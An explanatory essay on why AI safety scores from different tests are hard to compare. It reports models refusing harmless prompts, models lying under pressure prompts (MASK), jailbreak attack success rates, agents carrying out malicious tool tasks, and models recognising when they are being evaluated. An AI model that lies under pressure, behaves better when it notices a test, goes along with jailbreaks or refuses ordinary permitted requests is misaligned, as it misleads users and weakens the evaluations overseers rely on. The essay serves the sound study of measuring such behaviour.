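# Comparing AI safety scores when each test defines honesty, harmlessness or situational awareness in its own way

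## What it takes to compare two scores

AI safety tests are standardised ways to score how an AI model behaves, such as how often a language model states something false or helps with a harmful request. Developers publish results when they release a model, and independent firms and government institutes run their own tests. Many scores have everyday names such as honesty, harmlessness or situational awareness (a model's grasp of what it is and its circumstances). Two tests can share a name but produce their scores in different ways, so it is often unclear what to conclude when one model scores 18 and another scores 40.

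In a hypothetical test, models A and B get the same 100 factual questions and may decline to answer any of them. Model A gets 70 right and 18 wrong and declines 12. Model B gets 40 right and 24 wrong and declines 36. Which model counts as more honest depends on how the test defines honesty.

One evaluator counts wrong answers across the whole test. Model A gets 18% wrong and Model B gets 24% wrong, so A does better. Another evaluator looks only at the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often it guessed instead of declining. Model A guessed on 18 of 30 such questions (60%) and Model B on 24 of 60 (40%), so B does better. Both evaluators used the same answers and calculated correctly, and either could report the result as "honesty".

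This section calls the first figure the error rate and the second the guessing rate. Papers call both the hallucination rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) equates the error rate with the "rate of hallucination", and Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, calls the same formula the "Hallucination Rate". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination rate" for the guessing rate in *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis.

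A short formula connects the two:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

The error rate is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for model A and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 for model B. A's is lower only because A knows more. Someone who prefers the guessing rate will object that knowledge isn't honesty, and that a model shows its honesty when it doesn't know the answer. Someone who prefers the error rate can reply that people who use A hear fewer falsehoods. The guessing rate is also calculated on a different set of questions for each model. A's 30 missed questions may be harder than B's 60, with more tempting wrong answers, so the two rates may not be comparable.

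The formulas are easy to confuse. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, described the Artificial Analysis figure as wrong answers divided by total answers, but it gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and a figure of 88%, which would add up to 142% of the questions. The 88% makes sense as a guessing rate that applies only to the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which means it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones then gives roughly 13 per hundred questions, which matches the overall score of 13 that the newsletter reported.

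### The parts of a test

The 100 questions and a rule for scoring the responses make up a *benchmark*. Each question is an *item*; in other benchmarks an item may be a prompt or a whole staged scenario. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes the raw result of any such test as a response matrix, which is a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and an entry recording how that model did on that item. In the invented case, the table has two rows and 100 columns, and each entry is right, wrong or declined. A *score* is a number computed from the table, so the error rate and the guessing rate are two scores from the same table.

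A *judge* fills in the entries. It can be a person, a text-matching rule, a classifier or another language model. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a test of short factual questions and uses a version of ChatGPT to mark each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The judge in AA-Omniscience is also a language model, but it has a fourth option, "partially correct", for an answer such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8. These choices can matter as much as the formula. Suppose 8 of B's 24 wrong answers were hedged guesses ("possibly 1912, but I'm not sure") and A never hedged. A more lenient judge that counts a hedged guess as declining would lower B's error rate from 24% to 16%, below A's 18%, with the same items and the same formula.

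Honesty is the *target property* here, the thing the evaluator wants to learn about. Psychologists call this a construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes constructs, which nobody can measure directly, from criteria, which can be measured directly, such as "wrong answers on these 100 questions, as marked by this judge". To connect a construct to a criterion, an evaluator needs an *operational definition*, which defines a word by giving the procedure for measuring it. The error rate and the guessing rate, each with its items and its judge, are two operational definitions of honesty.

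*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to give a precise operational definition of what they measure and to list what it leaves out. But the guide mostly covers capabilities, meaning what tasks a model can do. It sets aside tests of propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and honesty and harmlessness are largely propensities.

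Here are the scores for A and B under the two formulas and two others in use. Şenol also reports the share of attempted answers that are wrong, and Jackson and colleagues rank models by an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

| Figure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 18% | 24% | A |
| Guessing rate | wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 60% | 40% | B |
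| Error among attempts | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 20% | 38% | A |
| Index | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 52 | 16 | A |

Three of the four favour A, which settles nothing, since all three reward a model for knowing more.

### Four kinds of comparison

The safest comparison is between two models on one test, because the items, judge and formula are the same for both. The result still applies only to that test's operational definition. A lower guessing rate shows that model B guesses less often when it lacks the answer, but the claim that B is more honest needs a further argument. The test conditions also have to match. NAAIMES recommends identical scoring for every model, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Such differences can change a score substantially. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation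 metrics*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful harness (the set of tools around the model) and 63% with the benchmark's standard one.

People also compare one model's results on two tests. OpenAI's launch post for Astra, in September 2026, gave it a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the model at its maximum effort setting. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the items and the scoring differ. It is hard to work out how much each difference contributes to the 47-point gap. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's documentation of its internal test doesn't even give the number of items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, also uses the phrase "response-level hallucination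 rate". This is the share of responses with any error, in conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, so a long reply with one false sentence counts as a failure.

Comparing two models on two different tests is riskier still. A buyer does this when reading one developer's report for A and another's for B. If the reports give A's error rate (18%) and B's guessing rate (40%), A looks more than twice as good. If they give A's guessing rate (60%) and B's error rate (24%), B looks better by an even wider margin. Both comparisons come from the same 200 answers. Each gap combines the difference between the models with the difference between the tests, and the buyer can't separate the two from the gap alone.

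The last comparison follows one model over time on a test that its makers have revised without changing its name. When Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark in October 2026, it dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes this to the dataset, "not model regression". Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, rose to 46 from the 43 that Artificial Analysis had listed before the revision. A reader who saw only the two scores might think the model had improved. OpenAI similarly warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores in its older system cards are generally not directly comparable with those in a new card unless the new card reports them again.

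### Order, difference and level

The least can go wrong when the reader only wants to know which model does better. More can go wrong when the reader wants to know how much better, and the most when the reader wants to know how well a model does in absolute terms.

Two tests give the same order for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but very different gaps between them. OpenAI's launch figures were 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, a difference of 8 points. Artificial Analysis measured 51% and 92%, a difference of 41. The ratios differ too, since Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's on OpenAI's figures and a little over half on Artificial Analysis's. The levels are also far apart, and a hospital or law firm would take quite different precautions with a model described as "wrong about one time in twenty-five" than with one that "guesses on half of what it doesn't know".

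A change of formula affects the ranking of two models less readily than it affects their scores, and the formula above shows why. The error rate and the guessing rate can rank two models in opposite ways only if the more accurate model is also the readier to guess, as A is, and the gap in accuracy is large enough. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The error rates are therefore 75% and 26%, and the guessing rates are 99% and 33%. Although o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, it guessed far more often and scored worse on both measures. A change of formula doesn't always change a ranking, but someone has to check each case, using the full counts of right, wrong and declined answers.

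Absolute levels matter most where a rule sets a threshold. Suppose a regulator allowed no more than 20% "dishonest answers". A would pass and B would fail if the regulator measured dishonesty by the error rate, but both would fail if it used the guessing rate.

### What a confidence interval covers

Careful evaluators publish a confidence interval with each score, a range that allows for *sampling error*, the effect of chance in which questions the test included. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, points out that evaluators often don't make clear whether the interval is for benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider pool of similar questions. The interval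 for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to allow for the choice of questions, and NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

With only 100 questions, sampling error alone makes both rankings of A and B uncertain. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 6-point gap in error rates has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the 20-point gap in guessing rates has a margin of about 21.

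If the test grows to 10,000 questions with the same proportions, the margins shrink to a tenth of their size. Model A's error rate is 18% and Model B's is 24%, each give or take 0.8 points. Model A's guessing rate is 60%, give or take 1.8 points, and Model B's is 40%, give or take 1.2 points. The extra data puts both evaluators' rankings beyond reasonable doubt, but the rankings are still opposite.

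The wider pool in NIST's definition consists of similar questions, all scored the same way. An interval can therefore account for questions the evaluator didn't ask, but not for a judge or formula the evaluator didn't use. When only the questions change, scores can be very stable. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. This is good evidence that the index doesn't depend on a lucky choice of questions, but it doesn't show that the index measures honesty.

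The interval may also leave out variation caused by changes in set-up. OpenAI's published hallucination rate for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. Most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run, a spokesperson told Forlini, and a few points is most of a 4.2% score.

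### The question and three answers

Models A and B at least answered the same questions. Published safety tests usually differ in their items, judges and formulas, and the individual responses needed to recompute one score as another are often unavailable. Can scores from different tests be compared at all, and could a property that exists independently of any test make them comparable?

One view is that each test defines its own property. This is a form of operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's idea that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure for measuring it. On this view, A is better on one property, B is better on another, and there is no further fact about honesty. A second view is that the tests share an underlying property, so there is a fact about which model is more honest, and each score is stronger or weaker evidence of it. A third view is that evaluators only need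 an agreed definition. If they settle which quantity they want to estimate, and over what range of cases, they can compare A with B without deciding whether honesty exists apart from the tests.

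## How tests define honesty, harmlessness and situational awareness

A model that replied "No comment" to everything would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on several well-known safety tests. Working out such a model's score is a quick way to find out what a test rewards.

### Honesty as saying true things

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The model writes a short answer to each question, and a person marks it true or false. Answers must be literally true, so a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, is marked false. The main score is the percentage of answers marked true.

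An answer passes if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" passes even when the model could have given the right answer. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful, so they also report how many answers are informative. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A human participant scored 94% for truth and 87% for truth and informativeness together.

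A TruthfulQA score could come from any of three procedures. In the first, people judge the tested model's answers. Because human marking is slow, the second uses a smaller GPT-3 model trained to imitate the human verdicts, which it matched on 90–96% of answers from models it had not seen in training. The third is a multiple-choice version with no judge, in which a program calculates how likely the tested model is to produce each of the true and false reference answers.

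The TruthfulQA score also depends on how the team chose the questions. They tested a first batch on GPT-3, discarded the questions it consistently got right, which left 437, and used that experience to write 380 more. Because the questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3, its score of 58% is weak evidence of how often it told the truth in ordinary use.

In 2021 larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA, apparently because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. Even larger models later reversed this trend, and developers began to report TruthfulQA results as evidence of honesty. But the newer models may have scored higher only because they had learned more facts.

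### Honesty as saying what the model believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes that objection and proposes a different test. A person can be honest but wrong, or know the truth and lie about it. The paper defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false, intending someone to accept it as true. To detect such a lie, an evaluator has to know what the model believes as well as what it says.

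Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model receives a *pressure prompt*, a scenario written by a person in which a false statement would serve some other goal. It might have to draft a press statement for an employer whom the truth would embarrass.
2. In separate conversations, the model gets a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions it also gets two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as its belief. If they don't, the model has "no belief" on the matter.
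3. A second language model reads the replies and extracts the position each one takes. A program then compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

A mismatch is a lie and a match is honest. A reply that avoids taking a position is evasive. The honesty score is

honesty score = 1 − P(lie)

where P(lie) is the number of lies divided by the number of examples. Evasive replies and cases of "no belief" stay in the total but don't count as lies, so the "No comment" model scores 100%.

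Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, comes close to that model. It lied in 13.1% of cases and was honest in 13.9%, both the lowest rates in the full results. In the remaining 73%, it either evaded the question or held no consistent belief. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested leaving those cases out and calculating honest replies as a share of honest replies and lies combined. The last column below applies that formula to the published results.

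| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | MASK honesty score | Honest share of honest-or-lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtakes the small Llama model under the reader's formula. One of MASK's creators replied that a model that always evades should count as lying 0% of the time, and that dropping different examples for different models might make the comparison unfair. The guessing rate has the same weakness. The creator also conceded that some evasions mislead. MASK covers only false statements, so a model that deceives by omission is scored as evasive.

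A stricter version runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts the model as lying if it lies even once. GPT-4o's rate rises from 44.5% to 63.0%, and Llama 3.2 1B's from 13.1% to 35.8%. Counting how often a model lies and checking whether it ever lies are both reasonable ways to measure honesty, but they produce very different scores.

Ren and colleagues' main finding, across 27 models, is that accuracy (how often a model's beliefs were correct) rose steeply with the amount of computation used in training, while the honesty score tended to fall. The rank correlations were 0.87 and −0.60. Part of the fall occurs because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. When the team removed those cases, the correlation weakened but stayed negative, and in the ten-run version it disappeared. The forum post therefore expresses confidence only that honesty doesn't improve with scale,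 and leaves open whether it gets worse.

This definition depends on what counts as a "belief". Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether language models believe anything, and use consistency between answers as their measure. They don't apply it to the 27% of examples behind the public leaderboard in which the prompt itself supplies the relevant fact. Those examples have no belief questions, so they treat whatever the model has just read as its "belief".

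That leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK*, uses 500 examples that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In the September 2025 update, the top score was 96.1. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3, a statistical tie with the top score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3 without extended reasoning and 82.1 with it, and Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.6. Scale AI notes that evasive replies and missing beliefs make up roughly 25–35% of the total across models. If that range holds for the leaders, a model scoring 95 gave a plainly honest answer only 60–70% of the time.

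### When a false statement is only a role

The definition also requires intent, but MASK has no step that checks for it. Ren and colleagues tried to build intent into the scenarios by leaving out obvious fiction and choosing situations where a false statement could deceive someone. But many prompts still assign the model a role, and it is debatable whether a model playing a press officer is lying when it writes a misleading press release.

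xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has reported results under both answers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) used a modified MASK with the original kind of scoring and gave a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20. A few months later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gave 0.67% on a test called MASK-Rectified. Its grading doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of doing so. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90% for the next model. The drop from 27% to 0.67% mixes a new model with a new rule, and neither of the later cards gives a score under the old rule that would separate the two.

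Some evidence supports the original rule. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question meant to take it out of its role, and its own account of whether it had lied matched MASK's verdict in 83.6% of cases. This shows that the model could tell which statements were false. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that was only playing a role would also say, once out of it, that its statements were untrue.

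Anyone who runs MASK can also change other parts of the test. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a version in a public collection of test code from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has settings for the judge models and for how many times the belief question is repeated. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic judge's verdicts 86.4% of the time. An error rate of that size could easily hide a difference of one or two points between models.

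### Honesty as not guessing

In AA-Omniscience, the source of the guessing rate, a model answers 6,000 short factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, without search tools. The test does not put the model under pressure or measure its beliefs. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. The test therefore measures, in part, how well a model follows an instruction to be cautious. In the guessing rate, which Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate, a partially correct answer raises the denominator but not the numerator, so vague answers can lower the rate. The "No comment" model gets 0%, the best possible result. On the index of right minus wrong answers, it gets 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original paper.

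A small model can score well on this formula by declining to answer. In the results published after GPT-6 Astra's release in autumn 2026, Jackson and colleagues list the lowest hallucination rate as 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. The next lowest rates are 12% and 13%. To score 1%, MiniCPM5-1B must have declined to answer nearly all the questions it didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and GPT-6 Astra was among the leaders on the index, with a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort. Few people would choose MiniCPM5-1B over either model as a source of facts, though it would be hard to call MiniCPM5-1B dishonest.

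Calibration, a closely related measure, compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. In xAI's version, the model answers very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and gives a confidence between 0% and 100% for each answer. The evaluator sorts the answers into ten bands by confidence and measures the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band. A model that averages 90% confidence in a band and gets 90% of those answers right has no error in that band, however many questions it gets wrong overall.

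Grok 4 took all three kinds of test. It guessed on 64% of the AA-Omniscience questions that it couldn't answer correctly, lied in 43% of the modified MASK examples and had a calibration error of 58 points. All three results are bad, and each could be reported as an "honesty" score between 0 and 100. But an evaluator has no obvious way to tell whether Grok 4 is worse at admitting ignorance than at resisting pressure.

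Even a narrower trait, such as sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), can be measured in different ways. xAI reports two tests of it, and Grok 4.20 improved on Grok 4 much more in one than in the other. In the first, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, and the score is how often the model's answer changes. It fell from 7% for Grok 4 to 4% for Grok 4.20. In the second, the model sees two versions of a conversation in which the user holds opposite beliefs, for example about whether aliens are real, and the score is the share of pairs that get substantially different replies. It fell from 36% to 35%.

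### Harmlessness as refusing

Most tests of harmlessness look simpler, because the model only has to refuse. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) combines a list of harmful behaviours with automated *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A classifier judges whether the model did the harmful thing in each output. The score, called the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that worked. SORRY-Bench (Xie et al., 2024) spreads its unsafe requests evenly over several dozen topics, and the score is the share that the model fulfils.

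What counts as harmful depends on the list. xAI tests refusals with several thousand prompts that break its own safety policy, so a request that another company allows could count as a violation. And the same model can look very different from one list to the next. These are the failure rates that xAI reports for Grok 4.20, from tests that all measure whether it goes along with misuse:

| What the model faces | Failure rate |
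|---|---|
| Single harmful requests in six languages | 0% |
| Harmful requests with a jailbreak in the user's message | 1% |
| Scenarios built by an automated auditor, chat | 14% |
| Scenarios built by an automated auditor, with tools | 18% |
| The auditor's scenarios, with a system prompt that encourages misuse | 32% |
| AgentHarm: malicious tasks to carry out with tools, no jailbreak | 30% |

A model that refuses every harmful question in a chat may still carry out nearly a third of the malicious tasks it gets as an agent. With a hostile system prompt, Grok 4 carried out 16% of these tasks, half the rate of Grok 4.20. xAI attributes Grok 4.20's higher rate to better instruction following, which it also tentatively credits for the improvement on MASK. If both explanations are right, the same change improved one safety score and worsened another.

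Tests grouped under the same heading can show changes in opposite directions. xAI reports that between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the success rate of attacks fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on its standard jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark.

Test designers must also choose how to combine different harms. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, criticise HarmBench for reporting one attack success rate across very different categories. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chats, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates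 gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but its own inputs give about 900.) This method estimates how often failures happen but not how bad they are, and one failure on self-harm could easily do more damage than the 900 others.

### The cost of refusing

The "No comment" model has an attack success rate of 0% on HarmBench and fulfils none of SORRY-Bench's requests. A second kind of test measures whether a model refuses safe requests. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which is a routine computing task, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has 80,000 prompts, written with the help of language models, that seem harmful but are not. Refusing a safe prompt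 counts as a failure, so the "No comment" model fails on all of them. A model that complied with everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts and as badly as possible on the harmful ones.

A model's rate of helping with harmful requests and its rate of refusing harmless ones each mean little without the other, and developers don't always publish both. xAI writes that it trains Grok 4.20 to avoid refusing sensitive but legitimate questions. The model card reports how often Grok 4.20 helped with harmful requests, but not how often it refused harmless ones.

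Some evaluators average the two kinds of test. Stanford's HELM Safety, launched in 2024, combines five benchmarks, including HarmBench and XSTest. The average then depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. Suppose four tests use harmful requests and one uses harmless requests. The "No comment" model gets 100 on each of the four and 0 on the last, for an average of 80. A model that refuses 78% of the harmful requests and answers 85% of the harmless ones averages 79.4, slightly below the useless model. If the two kinds had equal weight, the useless model would average 50 and the other 81.5.

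Broader averages are even harder to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a Risk Index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. They include tests of lying (MASK), agents' resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of dangerous biology questions, calibration on Humanity's Last Exam and harmful behaviour in text adventure games. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at the time, 33.6. The Center runs every test on every model itself, which makes the ranking consistent. But a one-point improvement in the index could come from a six-point drop in lying on MASK or a six-point drop in overconfidence on exam questions, which are not equivalent gains in safety.

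Some newer tests score more than whether the model refuses. In the self-harm test that xAI reports for Grok 4.6, a model passes only if it declines to assist and directs the user to help. Grok 4.6 failed 0.84% of the time and Grok 4.5 failed 0.50%. The "No comment" model would fail every case on this test, but it would pass every case on an ordinary refusal test with the same prompts.

### Situational awareness as knowledge, recognition or remark

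People agree that more honesty and harmlessness are better in a model, but they don't agree on whether more situational awareness is. An assistant needs some to be useful, since it should know that it is an AI and can't see the user's room. However, a model that can recognise a safety test might behave better during the test than elsewhere.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, treats situational awareness as knowledge. It has more than 13,000 questions and tasks in seven categories. Some ask about facts, such as what the model is and how it can act on the world. Others require the model to recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour or work out whether text comes from training, testing or real use. The score is mostly the share of correct answers. Some correct answers depend on the model, such as the date its training data ends, so different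 models don't take exactly the same test.

Needham and colleagues (2025) measured one part of situational awareness, whether a model can recognise a test. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and had models estimate the probability that each was an evaluation. The score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher probability than a randomly chosen real conversation. A perfect model scores 1, while one that guesses or calls everything a test scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. Because the models were asked directly, the score doesn't show whether they would have considered the question unprompted.

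A third measure, common among developers, is how often a model says during a test that it is being tested. xAI calls this verbalised evaluation awareness and found it in 9% of the automated audits of Grok 4.20, compared with 10% for Grok 4 and 8% for Grok 4.1. A model may be aware without saying so, as xAI warns, and the "No comment" model would score 0%. xAI also reworked the auditing software to make the scenarios more realistic, which could lower the rate even if the model had not changed.

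The second and third measures can easily disagree. Suppose an evaluator gives two models 100 tests and 100 real conversations. Model C mentions being tested in 9 of the tests and in none of the real conversations, while Model D mentions it in 40 of each. By the count of remarks during tests, D is more than four times as aware as C. But D's remarks carry no information about whether it is in a test, while C's are always correct. An evaluator needs the real conversations to see this difference, and a rate calculated only from audits leaves them out. C might also have recognised 80 of the tests but mentioned it in only 9, in which case the 9% rate would greatly understate how many it recognised.

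### How well benchmarks state their definitions

Bean and colleagues (2025) had a team of experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, covering abilities as well as safety. Roughly four in five benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but close to half of those definitions were contested. Only about one in six benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 79 of them (38%), the creators explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative. The review draws a comparison with temperature scales, which are comparable because physical reference points such as the freezing point of water anchor them.

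The other 62% may still have defined their terms precisely, using definitions their creators made up. But precise definitions, even those drawn from established work, aren't enough to make two tests comparable. TruthfulQA and MASK both set out exactly what passes, and MASK takes its definition of lying from the philosophical literature, yet a sincere mistake fails TruthfulQA and passes MASK.

The review also covers how the benchmarks test and score models. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. Most benchmarks (143, or 68%) test a single exchange in isolation, the setting in which Grok 4.20 refused almost everything.

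## The view that each test defines its own property

A sincere mistake counts against a model on TruthfulQA but not on MASK. An operationalist would say that neither test gets honesty wrong, because they measure two different properties with the same name. Most philosophers now regard operationalism as extreme and outdated, but the physicist Percy Bridgman had good reasons for proposing it, and some of them apply to AI safety tests.

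### Two kinds of length

Bridgman ran a high-pressure laboratory at Harvard. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, at which every existing gauge broke down. He had to invent a new way to measure these pressures, and then another each time he broke his own record.

Einstein's special theory of relativity impressed Bridgman even more. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein asked how anyone would find out, and proposed calling the events simultaneous if light from each reaches the midpoint between them at the same moment. Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, and the two flashes arrive together at the point on the platform halfway between the strikes. The middle of the train has moved forward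 by then, so the flash from the front reaches it first. By correctly following the same procedure, people on the platform conclude that the strikes were simultaneous and people on the train conclude that they weren't. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, argued that physicists could have left room for this discovery before any experiment by examining how they judged simultaneity.

Bridgman's main example is length. People measure a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly and counting. Surveyors measure a large piece of land by taping one base line and calculating the rest from the angles between lines of sight, which assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds. Nobody can check the distance to a star with a rod. Bridgman concluded that length by rod and length by light are, strictly speaking, two concepts that should have two names. In his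 most quoted sentence, he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

Moving objects show why he cared. One way to measure a moving streetcar is to board it with a metre stick. Another, which Einstein used, is to stay on the ground, mark where the two ends are at the same moment, and measure between the marks. The two methods agree when the streetcar is standing still. When it moves, the first still gives the resting length L₀, but the second gives

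L = L₀ × √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed of the streetcar and c is the speed of light. For a 10-metre streetcar travelling at 10 metres per second, the difference is about the width of an atomic nucleus, which nobody could detect. For an object at 87% of the speed of light, the second length is about half the first. Someone who had treated the two lengths as one quantity, because they agreed in every ordinary case, would be badly wrong in the unfamiliar one. Bridgman called such places "joints" in our concepts and wanted physicists to know where they were.

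### Intelligence as what the tests test

Four years before Bridgman's book, the psychologist Edwin Boring had defined intelligence in a similar way. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, he wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He wanted a narrow definition because the everyday word covers too much. The US army, for example, had competent surgeons who scored low on its intelligence tests. Boring saw no contradiction, since the surgeons had knowledge and skill that the tests didn't measure.

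But Boring offered his definition only as a starting point, to be extended as evidence came in. He noted that people who did well on one intelligence test tended to do well on another, and explained this by a "common factor" behind the tests. A strict operationalist wouldn't draw that inference. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, therefore warns against equating Boring's slogan with Bridgman's doctrine.

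Stanley Stevens, a former student of Boring's, took a stricter position in two 1935 papers. *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* (Verhaegh, 2020) recounts that Stevens wanted psychologists to define words like "experience" and "sensation" by operations that anyone could observe and repeat. The basic operation was discrimination, or telling two things apart. Psychologists who disagreed about what a sensation of loudness is could still agree on whether a listener had distinguished two tones. The papers were very influential in psychology, but they did not persuade Bridgman, who wrote in 1936 that he had washed his hands of Stevens.

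### The argument applied to safety tests

For two honesty tests, the operationalist argument runs as follows:

1. In a test report, "honest" means only that the model did well on the procedure the report describes.
2. Different procedures therefore define different properties.
3. TruthfulQA and MASK use different procedures. One checks answers against the facts, and the other checks statements made under pressure against the model's own answers to neutral questions.
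4. So their scores concern different properties.
5. One score can show more honesty than another only if both are amounts of the same property.
6. So nobody can compare a TruthfulQA score with a MASK score as amounts of honesty.

The operationalist view rules out some comparisons between tests. GPT-3 answered 58% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, and GPT-4o later got an honesty score of 55.5% on MASK. On this view, it would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-3 was slightly more honest, because the two tests measure different properties, as a ruler and a scale do.

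Even if the argument is right, evaluators can still compare two models on MASK and look for correlations between tests. TruthfulQA scores might predict MASK scores, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though height and weight are different properties.

One attraction of the view is that people can check the claims it permits. Anyone with the items, the judge and the formula can rerun MASK and see whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet lies in about 27% of the examples. It is much less clear how to check the claim that the model is "fairly honest".

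The view also avoids assumptions about a model's inner states. For an operationalist, "belief" in MASK is a name for consistent answers, so the score doesn't depend on whether language models believe anything. An operationalist also doesn't have to decide whether a model lies when it writes a false press release in the role of a press officer, because xAI's two rules for scoring role-play define two separate properties.

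The best reason for this view is that it stops people from applying a score to situations its test didn't cover. A physicist who had measured only slow objects had no right to assume that two ways of measuring length would agree at high speed. Similarly, Grok 4.20 refused single harmful requests in a chat but carried out many malicious tasks when it had tools. Someone who had called the first result "harmlessness" might have expected the agent to refuse too. Bridgman held that a concept has no meaning where nobody has performed the operations that define it, and that any statement about such cases is an extrapolation for future experiments to justify. Treating scores this way is a sensible default when a developer is about to give a model new powers.

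### How many properties are there?

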